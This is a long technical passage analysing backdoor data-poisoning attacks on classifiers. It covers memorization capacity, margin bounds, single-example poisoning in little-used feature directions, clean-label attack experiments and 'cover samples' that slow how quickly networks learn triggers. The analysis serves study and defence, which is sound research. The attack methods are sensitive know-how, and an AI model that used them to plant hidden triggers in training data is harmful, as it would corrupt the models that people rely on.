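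By Theorem 5, a random trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ if d is at least on the order of s·ln(s/δ)/γ². Manoj (2025) lowered this requirement to the order of (s + ln(1/δ))/γ² in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*. With s = 100 and δ = 1%, and ignoring constants, the requirement falls from about 921/γ² to about 105/γ².

#### Half-spaces on data that fill a region

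The capacity can also be zero for linear classifiers. Suppose the clean data are spread evenly over a disc, the true boundary is a line through the centre, and the class contains every rule with such a boundary. Turning the line by one degree misclassifies two thin wedges, which together contain about 0.56% of the clean data. Only the original line classifies clean data correctly with probability 1, so the class cannot memorize anything without making errors on clean data.

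Manoj and Blum prove this for convex regions in any number of dimensions. They assume that clean data have a positive probability of falling in every small ball inside the region, and they exclude points exactly on the true boundary.

An attacker could place every poisoned input at a single point of the disc. The overlap integral would then be zero, because a clean input has probability zero of falling exactly there. A flexible class could include a rule that labels this point differently from all the points around it, but a rule with a straight boundary can't do that.

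The same problem arises on the number line. Suppose a clean-label attacker places the 10 poisoned inputs in every 100 examples at exactly 0.37. The best threshold misclassifies all 10, because lowering it past 0.37 would misclassify more than 30 non-target inputs. If the attacker places them at 0.95 instead, the best threshold is just below 0.95 and misclassifies only the non-target inputs above it, which make up 2.5% of the data. So the forced error depends on where the poisoned inputs are, even when the overlap integral is zero.

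#### Rules with a limited number of sign changes

Capacity can be positive even when clean data cover the whole input space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class contains every rule that changes its prediction at most k times over that interval. If the true rule changes its prediction s times, the capacity is at least (k − s)/2, rounded down.

Each exception uses two changes, one to switch to the other label and one to switch back. If the true rule has one change and the class allows nine, the class can memorize at least four exceptions. With only one change to spare, this argument doesn't guarantee that the class can memorize any.

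The exceptions in this proof are single points. A patch can use one only if it sends all the chosen inputs to exactly that point. A trigger that adds a fixed amount would spread the inputs over an interval. If that interval lies between 0 and 1, clean data fall in it with positive probability, so no class can memorize the interval.

### When small triggers force margin errors

The always-black pixel needed a weight of 60 because the trigger size was only 0.1. With a trigger size of 0.01, it would need a weight of 600. A learner who limits the size of the weights can therefore make small triggers harder to fit. Manoj and Blum formalize this in Theorem 6.

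The labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the score of an input x is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩, where w is the list of weights. The learner counts a margin error whenever y⟨w, x⟩ is below 1, so a score avoids an error only if it has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. Let γ now be the largest margin that any weights can achieve on the clean data. The learner considers only weights with length at most 1/γ, which is just enough to avoid margin errors on clean data. The attacker may move an input a distance of at most γ.

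Suppose some permitted weights fit both a clean negative input x and its patched copy, which the attacker has relabeled as positive. The clean input must have a score of at most −1 and the patched copy a score of at least 1, so the trigger has to raise the score by at least 2. But the change in score is at most the length of the weights times the length of the trigger:

$$\langle w,\ \text{patch}(x)-x\rangle\ \leq\ \|w\|\cdot\|\text{patch}(x)-x\|\ \leq\ \frac1\gamma\cdot\gamma\ =\ 1.$$

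No permitted weights can do this. The same reasoning rules out any trigger shorter than 2γ, which is twice the length the theorem allows.

In Manoj and Blum's setting, the clean original of a patched example needn't be in the training set, so they add a statistical step. With enough data, weights that fit both the clean and patched samples would also fit nearly all fresh clean inputs and nearly all fresh patched ones. The weights would then fit both the clean and patched versions of some input, which is impossible.

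The theorem guarantees only that the margin error is above zero, but we can calculate its lowest possible value if the clean originals stay in the training set. Suppose the attacker takes 500 of 9,500 clean examples and adds a patched, relabeled copy of each. Any model in the class makes a margin error on at least one example in each original-copy pair, so it makes at least 500 margin errors. The weights with the largest clean margin make none on the 9,500 clean examples, so they make at most 500 in total. The lowest possible margin error is therefore 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

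A model can make a margin error on an example it classifies correctly. Suppose the clean data consist of a negative input at (−1, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0), so γ = 1. The attacker copies the negative input, adds 0.5 to the copy's second coordinate and labels it positive. Weights of (1, 4) give scores of −1, 1 and 1, which fit all three examples, but their length is about 4.1 and the limit is 1. Shrinking them to length 1 gives scores of about −0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. All three predictions are still correct, but all three examples now count as margin errors.

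A weight limit alone can't force ordinary training errors on linear classifiers, because shrinking the weight vector doesn't change the sign of the score. The limit does matter if the learner requires a margin. Manoj and Blum use the theorem to illustrate how a learner with some prior knowledge might notice a backdoor, and then prove that adversarial training can detect some attacks.

For clean-label attacks, a trigger shorter than γ doesn't force ordinary errors on linear classifiers either. The maximum-margin weights give every clean target input a score of at least 1, and the trigger lowers it by less than 1, so the score stays positive and the prediction stays correct. The poisoned input may still count as a margin error.

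### Fitting new data without disturbing the old

Memorization capacity tells us whether a suitable model exists, but a learner might not find it. Several later theories consider particular learning methods.

In *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a backdoor attack works well when adding the poisoned data barely changes the model's predictions on the original data. They expect the change to be small when the poisoned data are far from the original data. They base their argument on kernel methods and report supporting experiments with deep networks.

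A kernel smoother shows why distance helps. It predicts a label by averaging the training labels, giving more weight to nearby examples. With a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5, a training example at distance 2 gets only about 0.03% of the weight of one at distance zero. In the example where the trigger subtracts 4, the poisoned inputs around −1.5 would therefore have almost no effect on the prediction at 0.5.

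Thresholds can't change predictions in one place only. Lowering the threshold far enough to fit a poisoned input at −1.5 changes the prediction for every non-target input. Moving the poisoned input farther away doesn't help, so distance makes a backdoor easier only if the model class can change predictions locally.

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang and colleagues credit both Xian and colleagues and Manoj and Blum with useful insights into why backdoors work, but point out that neither theory quantifies how effective a given attack is. Wang and colleagues' own risk bounds are meant to do this.

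#### Learning the trigger by gradient descent

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, study how a two-layer network trains under a dirty-label patch attack. Each image contains one of K useful features, and the trigger replaces a background patch. In a simplified analysis without noise, they find that gradient descent learns both the features and the trigger if these are nearly perpendicular and the poisoned share is small. Too many relabeled examples would interfere with learning the features, and the network would learn the trigger very slowly if there were too few.

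The network learns the trigger before the features if the cube of the ratio of the trigger's length to a feature's length is much larger than 1/(rK), where r is the poisoned share of the data and K is the number of features. With ten features and 1% poisoning, 1/(rK) is 10, so the trigger has to be well over twice as long as a feature to meet this condition. A shorter trigger may still work, but the network won't necessarily learn it first.

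### One poisoned example

A single poisoned example can be enough to plant a complete backdoor in a linear model. It can raise the lowest achievable training error by at most one mistake, or 0.01 percentage points in a training set of 10,000, so the backdoor can force essentially no training error.

Earlier theory didn't guarantee this. Manoj and Blum's formula requires thousands of poisoned examples when the VC dimension is 100 and ε is 1%, if the unstated constant is around 1. Wang and colleagues' bound on backdoor risk divides the other error terms by the poisoned share, so poisoning one example in 10,000 multiplies those terms by 10,000.

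Peinemann and colleagues avoid this by studying learners that penalize large weights. Their attacker adds one long vector in a chosen direction to the training data and gives it the target label. The attacker doesn't need to see the clean data, but must know roughly how much they extend in that direction in total. After training, the attacker adds a vector in the same direction to any input they want the model to misclassify.

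For linear regression, the proof compares how the poisoned example and the clean data affect the weights during training. The poisoned example moves the model towards predicting its label, and this effect grows with the square of the example's vector length. The clean data can move the model the other way, but their effect grows only in proportion to that length. If the vector is long enough, the poisoned example has the larger effect, and the trained model must predict a value close to its label. Peinemann and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classification.

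The required length depends heavily on the direction. Suppose all labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, and the clean data's total extent in the chosen direction is 100. The theorem then requires a length of about 400 to guarantee that the model predicts at least 0.5 for a poisoned example labeled 1, even if the attacker knows the total exactly. If the clean data don't extend in that direction at all, a length of 1 is enough with the standard penalty setting. When the attacker knows only the mean and variance of the total, the formula adds a safety term. Peinemann and colleagues use the variance in this term, but Chebyshev's inequality requires the standard deviation. Correcting this changes the required length but not the overall conclusion.

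#### Unused and nearly unused directions

If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, the poisoned example doesn't change the model's predictions on clean data. The weights split into a part along that direction, which only the poisoned example affects, and a part perpendicular to it, which only the clean examples affect. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and the solution to the clean one is the same as it would be without the attack.

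When the direction isn't completely unused, Peinemann and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. For a training set of n examples, the clean risk is at most n/(n − 1) times the risk on the poisoned distribution, plus a term that is zero if clean data have zero probability of landing exactly on the poisoned point. For n = 1,000, the multiplier is only 1.001. However, this bound assumes that each training example is poisoned with probability 1/n, so about 37% of training sets would contain no poison. Raising the probability to 3/n reduces that share to about 5% and makes the bound only slightly weaker.

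Real datasets often have directions in which the data barely varies. Peinemann and colleagues poisoned two regression and two classification datasets in the direction where the data varied least, repeating each test on five random splits. On Spambase, a set of emails, one poisoned example made the classifier give the target label to every triggered test email, while accuracy on clean emails fell from 82.9% to 81.8%. On a set of phishing websites, the backdoor also worked every time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 92.4%.

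The poison was then placed in an added feature that was zero in every clean example. The clean and poisoned models gave the same predictions, to two decimal places, on 100 random test examples from each dataset.

This attacker has more freedom than the one in Manoj and Blum's theory, which fixes the patch in advance. The single poisoned example is an artificial vector rather than a patched copy of a real input, and for regression the attacker also adjusts the size of the later trigger to each input and to the trained model. Manoj and Blum's learner may choose any model with the lowest training error, so it could fit one poisoned example without giving the target label to other inputs with the same trigger. The weight penalty removes much of the learner's freedom, so one example can have a predictable effect on the model.

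## How do expressive networks avoid training error, and at what cost?

Yu and colleagues say in the second half of Remark B.1 that poison will not cause a large training error if the networks in the class have strong expressive ability. This is correct for a class that can fit any labels on any distinct inputs. But a network that memorizes conflicting labels may do worse on new data than one that ignores them.

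Both lower bounds on forced error are negative for such a class, and so uninformative, because its Rademacher complexity is about 1/2. To show that the forced error is zero, we need a model that fits the poisoned data.

High complexity isn't enough either if we measure it only on clean non-target inputs, as the proposition does, because the class has to be expressive where the poisoned inputs land. Suppose a class contains every possible labelling of the inputs between 0 and 1, but all of its rules predict the non-target class below 0 and the target class above 1. Its complexity on clean non-target inputs is 1/2, the maximum. But if the trigger subtracts 4 from target inputs, the poisoned inputs land below 0 and every rule gets all of them wrong.

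### Networks that can fit any labels

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d features. The network uses ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each, so 103,072 weights are enough.

The construction has three steps:

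1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, so that all n numbers are different, and sort them.
2. Give each of the n ReLU units a switch-on point just below one of these numbers. The unit outputs zero for all smaller numbers.
3. Set the n output weights from left to right. Each new unit corrects the output for its own input without changing the output for any earlier one.

Clean and poisoned inputs can be very close together. To output 0 for a clean input at 0.3700 and 1 for a poisoned input at 0.3701, the network must have an average slope of 10,000 between them. The theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the size of the weights.

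Deeper networks need fewer units to fit the training data. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) shows that three hidden layers can fit any classification dataset of N distinct inputs if the first two have about 2√N units each and the third has four units per class. For CIFAR-10, layers of 448, 448 and 40 units are enough. The paper also shows that a network with one hidden layer needs at least N − 2 ReLU units to fit every dataset of N distinct inputs. A ReLU network's output along any line consists of straight pieces, and with fewer units there are too few pieces to fit labels that keep alternating along the line.

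Yun and colleagues assume distinct inputs so that the labels are consistent, and they leave out ImageNet's inconsistently labelled items when applying their result to it. The Rademacher bound can show that exact duplicates force errors, even for a very flexible class. In the earlier example with inputs recorded to two decimals, a lookup table with an entry for each of the 200 possible values has a complexity of about 0.056 with 10,000 examples. With a million examples, this falls to 0.0056, because each entry must fit thousands of random signs. The bound then guarantees a forced error of about 8.8% with 95% probability.

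#### Fewer parameters than examples

If the inputs are at least a distance δ apart, a network can fit N examples with far fewer than N parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, use about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their network is 12 units wide but about √N layers deep. It turns each input into a single number and sorts the numbers into about √N groups. For each group, it stores the numbers and their labels as the binary digits of two very long integers. Later layers read these digits one by one until they find the entry that matches the input.

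The network needs few weights because each weight stores many bits. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 50,000 examples need about 224 weights of 224 bits each, or about 50,000 bits in total. Vardi and colleagues prove that this precision is necessary for so few weights. Ordinary networks store each weight in 32 bits or fewer, so they can't use this construction on large datasets. The √N count also requires inputs with at most about √N features. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, so the first layer alone would need more than 3,000 weights.

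The required size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. An attacker who moves the poisoned inputs ten times closer to clean ones therefore makes them only slightly harder to memorize. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the result to networks with a range of widths W and depths L. For a fixed number of features and C classes, they need

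$$W^2L^2\log W\ \text{ of the order of }\ N\left(\log\frac1\delta+\log C\right).$$

They also prove lower bounds that depend on the minimum distance δ between data points. Yang and Yang cite Siegel's result that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N once 1/δ is exponentially large in N. Vardi and colleagues note that without any minimum distance, a network needs at least order N parameters to fit every dataset.

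### Does training find these solutions?

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Yun and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, quickly finds a very good fit if it starts close enough to a perfect one. Their proof doesn't cover how training gets that close.

Experiments with random labels give more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues fit random labels on CIFAR-10 and also trained an Inception network on randomly labeled ImageNet images. The network matched 95.2% of more than a million labels from 1,000 classes, although they hadn't tuned the training settings for this task.

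Trained networks fit far fewer examples than is theoretically possible. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) trained networks on larger and larger samples until they could no longer reach 100% training accuracy. They checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping too soon. Networks trained on random labels could fit significantly fewer examples than they had parameters. Networks trained on the original labels could fit more, and convolutional networks, which are designed for images, could fit more images than they had parameters.

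The labels in most backdoor training sets are much closer to the original labels than to random ones, which makes them easier to fit. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) calculates the effect for linear classifiers in an idealized high-dimensional setting where some labels follow a linear rule and the rest are random. When all labels are random, the classifier can fit up to two examples per input feature. This limit rises as the share of random labels falls, and grows without bound as the share approaches zero.

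Memorization also requires repeated passes through the data. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained convolutional networks on up to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had to be about a third wider to fit random labels on twice as many images. The number of passes needed for 95% training accuracy followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of images. For the full dataset, the formula gives about 36 passes with random labels and 12 with true ones.

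### When does a larger class help on new data?

The number-line example (η = 0.5, α = 0.2) shows why it matters whether training error comes from a weak class or from conflicting labels. When the trigger subtracts 4, thresholds are too weak to fit the poisoned data, and switching to interval rules removes the error on both the training set and fresh poisoned data.

When the trigger subtracts 2, the labels conflict. A larger class can reduce the training error to zero, but the overlap floor keeps the error on fresh poisoned data at 10% or more.

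Some rules do worse than this floor. A nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training input. It makes no training errors when the training inputs are distinct, because each is its own nearest neighbour. Between 0 and 1, a share p = 1/6 of the training inputs have the target label. So with a large training set, the nearest neighbour of a new input in this range has the target label with probability 1/6, whatever the new input's own label.

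Of 100 fresh examples from the poisoned distribution, on average 50 are clean non-target inputs, 10 are poisoned and 40 are untouched target inputs. The rule gets 1/6 of the clean non-target inputs wrong and 5/6 of the poisoned ones, which is 8.3 mistakes in each group. It gets the target inputs right, so the total error is 16.7%. On clean data, half of the inputs are non-target and the rule gets 1/6 of those wrong, so the error is 8.3%. Both figures agree with the standard nearest-neighbour formulas in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023). Within the noisy region, the error is 2p(1 − p) on noisy data and p on clean data, where p is 1/6 in this example.

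The table compares this rule with three others. The three-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the three closest training inputs, and a training input counts as one of its own neighbours. The "threshold with exceptions" rule predicts the target class for inputs above 1.5 and for those in a tiny interval around each poisoned training input.

| Rule, trigger −2 | Training error | Error on fresh poisoned data | Error on clean data |
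|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Three neighbours | 8.3% | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Threshold with exceptions | 0% | 10% | almost 0% |

The last row shows that memorization doesn't have to damage other predictions. We can make the intervals so narrow that a new input almost never falls in one. The damage from memorizing therefore depends on how far the effect of each exception spreads and how many exceptions there are.

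Neither of the nearest-neighbour rule's extra errors makes the backdoor reliable. Subtracting 2 from a new non-target input gives a value between −2 and −1, whose nearest neighbour is the lowest training input, so the rule gives every triggered input the same label. The backdoor works on all of them if that training input is poisoned, which has a probability of 1/6, and on none of them otherwise.

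### What memorization costs trained networks

Kornowski and colleagues study a setting much like the region between 0 and 1 in this example. The inputs are spread evenly over that interval, the true label is always the same, and each recorded label is wrong with probability p. Their results are for two-layer ReLU networks that fit every label, which training with the logistic loss would eventually produce under their assumptions. With enough data, the error on clean labels lies between a constant times p⁵ and a constant times √p. Under a stronger assumption about where training ends, the error is proportional to p, as it is for nearest neighbours.

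The p⁵ comes from runs of five neighbouring training inputs that all have the wrong label. The network must predict the wrong label throughout at least one gap between inputs in such a run, so it gets new inputs there wrong.

The result is different when the inputs have many features. Kornowski and colleagues show that networks can fit all the wrong labels while the clean error goes to zero, if the number of features grows fast enough with the sample size. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks trained with gradient descent on high-dimensional, linearly separable data with a constant share of wrong labels. These networks behave more like the threshold with exceptions.

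Photographs have thousands of pixels, but image networks don't always get this benefit. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) randomly flipped labels in a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNets until they fitted every label. Clean test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and more training data didn't remove the increase. Across their classification experiments, the error seemed to approach a line with slope one, so flipping 10% of the labels would add about 10 percentage points. They call this "tempered" overfitting because the harm is limited but doesn't disappear.

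More recent experiments suggest that large, deep networks can fit wrong labels with little harm. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to distinguish 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs. They added 1,400 photographs of cars, each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". In smaller or shallower networks, accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorized the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and got little worse afterwards. The pattern was the same when the random labels were on cats and dogs, which is closer to a conflict between clean and poisoned inputs.

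The two sets of experiments are partly compatible, because a network can keep improving until it fits every label and still remain above the lowest possible error. But in another experiment by Mallinar and colleagues, on house numbers, ResNets that stopped early had low clean error, while those that fitted every label did not. How much memorization increases error therefore seems to depend on the network and the data. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive conditions under which fitting every label is best for a simpler kind of model, but they leave open how deep networks reach a similar state.

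### What limits memorization in practice

A strict limit on the weights removes models from the hypothesis class, so it can raise the forced error. Stopping training early only affects which model the learner finds, so the forced error stays the same, but the learner may end up with a training error much higher than the minimum.

#### Weight decay

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, which makes steep changes in the output harder to learn. Suppose a network on the number line must output at most −1 for non-target inputs and at least 1 for target inputs. If its slope can't exceed 100, it can fit two inputs with different labels only if they are at least 0.02 apart. With 10,000 training examples and a trigger of −2, about 6,000 inputs lie between 0 and 1, with an average gap of 0.00017. Changing the output by 2 across a gap of that size requires a slope of about 12,000.

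Ordinary weight decay is often too weak to prevent memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that, with weight decay at its default setting on CIFAR-10, Inception and a network with three hidden layers still fitted all of the random labels, and a network with one hidden layer fitted 99.2%. Only AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, weight decay reduced Inception's training accuracy on random labels from 95.2% to 87.8%.

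The form of the penalty matters too. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a penalty that pushes weight matrices towards low rank, so they use fewer independent directions. On MNIST with 60% label noise, networks trained with this penalty had clean accuracy 17.8 percentage points higher than those trained with ordinary weight decay, and they memorized fewer of the wrong labels.

#### Data augmentation

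Data augmentation makes small random changes to each input each time the network trains on it. Suppose we shift each input on the number line by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. The shifted copies of each input then cover an interval of length 0.02, which overlaps the intervals of hundreds of neighbours. Fitting a poisoned input at one exact point no longer reduces the error much, so the lowest possible error on the augmented data is close to the 10% floor.

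Ordinary image augmentation rarely turns one photograph into another, so it creates much less conflict. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network reached 99.9% training accuracy on random CIFAR-10 labels with random cropping, and 99.3% with random flips and rotations, but it needed more passes through the data and a change to one training setting.

#### Early stopping

Networks often learn the common pattern before they memorize exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in fully connected networks with 20% to 80% label noise. After five passes through the data, the networks had memorized at most 3% of the corrupted labels. With 20% noise, they predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples, so their training error was still close to 20%. Memorization began after about 10 to 12 passes, and after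 200 passes they had memorized 96% to 98% of the corrupted labels. Test accuracy had peaked between passes three and six.

*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite order in networks learning arithmetic, which fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. Each training step used the whole dataset, while most training uses small batches. A similar early pattern appeared on MNIST with the same kind of training. Early stopping would be a poor defence in these cases.

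#### Single-pass training

If a network sees each example only once, we can test it on each one just before training on it. The network hasn't had a chance to memorize the example, so the average result estimates its error on fresh poisoned data during training, with no correction needed for Rademacher complexity. With the −2 trigger, this error is at least 10% on average, however large the network is.

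The final network could still have memorized some examples after one pass, but experiments suggest that this is hard for networks of moderate size. Attri and Guth found that the number of passes needed to fit random labels levelled off at about 35 as the dataset grew, compared with about 10 for true labels. Mallinar and colleagues trained a fully connected network on noisy two-class MNIST data. After a single pass, its clean error approached zero as the training set grew. When they trained the same network until it fitted every label, some clean error remained.

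These limits apply to exceptions that a network has to memorize one at a time. A trigger that puts all the poisoned inputs in their own region, like the −4 trigger, gives the network a consistent pattern to learn. Every poisoned example supports the same prediction, so a network can learn the trigger from many different examples without seeing any of them twice.

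## Do backdoor attacks on deep networks raise training error?

Backdoor attacks usually raise a deep network's training error very little. Deep networks tend to learn triggers quickly, and some kinds of poison lower training error. Low training error helps the attacker, because the proven guarantees for clean-label attacks weaken as the network fits the poisoned data less well.

### Why attackers want a good fit

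For clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the trained network's errors on clean inputs and on how often the trigger fails.

Theorem 4.1, the clean-data bound mentioned earlier, multiplies training error by (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) and adds a sampling term. The multiplier rises from 4.2 when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class to 12 when they poison 80%, because poisoning leaves fewer clean target-class examples to judge the network by, and at 80% only one in five remains.

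That reasoning alone would justify a multiplier of 1/(1 − α), which is 1.1 when α is 10% and 5 when it is 80%. The rest of the multiplier comes from slack in the proof, which uses only half the expected number of untouched examples and adds the multipliers for target and non-target examples, 2/(1 − α) and 2, when the larger one would be enough.

The sampling term is a bigger problem. For the earlier example of a network with width 100 and depth 10, trained on CIFAR-10 with α = 10%, the term is about 16 if the unstated constant is 1, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem then guarantees nothing for a network of this size, even one that makes no training errors. The theorem is more useful for describing how training error and the poisoning rate affect the guarantee.

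#### When does fitting the poison make the trigger work?

A clean-label training set contains no triggered examples from other classes, so a network can fit it perfectly without learning the backdoor. In the number-line example (non-target inputs between 0 and 1, target inputs between 2 and 3, η = 0.5, α = 0.2), suppose the trigger subtracts 0.4. A threshold of 1.5 fits every training example, but the trigger never moves a non-target input above that threshold.

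Theorem 4.5 therefore adds three conditions on the trigger. They compare the network trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data:

- The trigger fools the clean network. When the trigger is on a target-class input, the clean network gives the target label an average probability of at most ε.
- The trigger looks much the same on every class. For any set of possible triggers, non-target inputs get a trigger from that set at most λ times as often as target inputs do. If every input gets the same trigger, λ is 1.
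- The poisoned network has learned to respond to the trigger itself. Subtract the clean network's probability for the target label from the poisoned network's. On average, this difference must be the same to within τ whether the input is the trigger alone or an image with the trigger on it. (This τ is unrelated to the overlap constant.)

If these conditions hold, the trigger's failure rate is at most on the order of λ/α times the training loss, plus terms for model complexity, sample size, ε, τ and λ.

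Together, the conditions explain how a backdoor can spread to classes the attacker never poisoned. The clean network gets most of the poisoned examples wrong, so a network that fits them must have learned something new. The third condition implies that what it learned depends on the trigger, and the second implies that it extends to other classes.

The theorem uses training loss instead of training error because, as Yu and colleagues point out, the network has to learn the poisoned data very well, not just classify it correctly. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded label. It is 0.01 for a probability of 99%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.3 for 10%.

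The average loss over the whole training set can be low even when the model fits the poisoned examples poorly. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, an average loss of 0.01 could mean an average of 1 on the poisoned examples and zero on the rest. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of only 37% for the target label.

#### High training error doesn't prove harm

Both theorems give upper bounds, so a high training error weakens the guarantees but doesn't show that the model makes errors on clean data. When the trigger on the number line subtracts 2, the best threshold has a training error of 10% but no clean error, and the backdoor fails. The multiplier at α = 0.2 is 4.5, so Theorem 4.1 would still allow a clean error of 45% plus the sampling term.

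### Test accuracy under attack

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Yu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images (a tenth of the target class) with a trigger limit of 16/255. A ResNet18 trained on the poisoned data classified 91% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93% after training on clean data. It gave the target label to 93% of triggered test images. Two other networks, VGG16 and a wide ResNet, lost one or two points of accuracy, and the attack succeeded 91% and 90% of the time.

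The next table shows the results for other limits, still with 1% of the images poisoned. Without poison, ResNet18 was 93% accurate and VGG16 was 92% accurate.

| Trigger limit | ResNet18 accuracy | ResNet18 attack success | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 92% | 33% | 91% | 48% |
| 16/255 | 91% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| 24/255 | 92% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| 32/255 | 92% | 99% | 92% | 99% |

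Attack success rises steeply with the limit, while accuracy barely changes. Some of the small drop in accuracy may be due to chance. At a limit of 16/255, ResNet18's accuracy was 93% with 0.6% of the images poisoned, 91% with 1% and 93% with 2%. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

These are test accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence about forced training error. The counting argument gives a firmer limit, which is that this much poison can force at most one percentage point of training error.

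A network may have fit the poisoned training data even if the backdoor is weak on test images. Yu and colleagues also tested networks on the triggers without any underlying image. At 8/255, ResNet18 gave 92% of these the target label, although the same triggers worked on only 33% of test images. They conclude that the network had learned the trigger, but an image's ordinary features compete with it. A poisoned training image should be easier to fit, because any target-class features that survive the trigger support the same label.

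#### Poisoning most of a class

Yu and colleagues then poisoned 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 target-class images in CIFAR-10, using nine triggers. Over this range, the multiplier in Theorem 4.1 rises from 4.5 to 12, and the ceiling on added training error rises from two percentage points to eight. Clean accuracy fell by at most four points, from 90–92% to 88–90%, and with one trigger it didn't fall at all. Yu and colleagues attribute the small decline to the limited size of the triggers.

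The largest fall, from 92% to 88%, came from a trigger that blends each target-class image (75%) with an image from another class (25%). If the second image made up 100% of the blend, the poisoned example would be an exact copy of a non-target image with the target label, so the two labels would truly conflict. At 25%, the poisoned example still differs from the non-target image, so a flexible enough network can fit both labels.

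On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, poisoning 0.8% of the training set means poisoning 80% of the target class. The attack succeeded 92% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. Forced error can't explain the whole four-point drop, since the poison can add at most 0.8 points to the lowest achievable training error. The rest must come from how well the trained network generalizes, or from chance.

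### How quickly do networks fit triggered examples?

Training loss is more direct evidence than test accuracy because it gives an upper bound on training error. If a network misclassifies an example, it gives the recorded label a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69. If the average loss on a group of examples is L, the network misclassifies at most a fraction L/0.69 of them. For an average loss of 0.01, that is at most 1.4% of the group.

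Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured the loss on clean and backdoored examples separately. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with each of nine attacks, including dirty-label and clean-label ones, and trained a small wide ResNet on each poisoned set. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on the backdoored examples than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the attacks, the average loss on backdoored examples was almost zero after two passes.

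Li and colleagues explain that a backdoor is easier to learn than ordinary classification. Clean photographs of birds vary widely, and some are hard to recognise, but a trigger links the poisoned examples simply and explicitly to the target label. The loss on the poisoned examples also fell faster with stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates. They argue that this is a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attacker whose trigger is hard to learn has to poison much more data.

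*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) supports this explanation with a different measurement. It adds a "shortcut" branch to the network and compares the size of its gradients, which determine how much each training step changes the weights, with those in the original branch. The ratio starts at about 1 for all examples. Over the first six passes through the training data, it stays there for clean examples but climbs for poisoned ones, to above 20 in the BadNets attack and above 1,000 in two others. The paper attributes this to poisoned examples all pushing the weights in a consistent direction, while clean examples push them in many. Gradients don't measure training error, so this is evidence about why triggers are easy to learn, not about how many examples the network finally gets right.

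The loss measurements also have limits. Li and colleagues plotted average losses, and they note that some backdoored examples can keep a high loss. The gap between clean and backdoored examples also closes with time, because many clean examples have a low loss after about 20 passes through the data. Data augmentation hinders these backdoors, and Li and colleagues trained without it, whereas Yu and colleagues trained their networks on randomly flipped or cropped images.

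#### Triggers that networks learn slowly

More recent work has found attacks where the network doesn't fit the poisoned examples first. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that networks typically learn the poison quickly when triggers are large and poisoning rates are high, but not reliably when triggers are small and rates are low. Attackers can also prevent this fast learning by adding "cover samples", which are triggered inputs that keep their correct labels. In their experiments with cover samples, networks fitted the clean examples before the poisoned ones.

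Cover samples create a mild form of label conflict. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 500 randomly chosen non-target images in a training set of 10,000 and relabels them as the target class. The attacker also adds the trigger to another 250 images, chosen in the same way, but keeps their original labels. These 250 are the cover samples. Nobody can tell which group a new triggered image belongs to. The best rule predicts the target class for all triggered images and gets the cover samples wrong, so its population error on the poisoned distribution is at least 2.5%. A large network can still memorize the 250 cover samples in the training set, so the forced training error may be zero.

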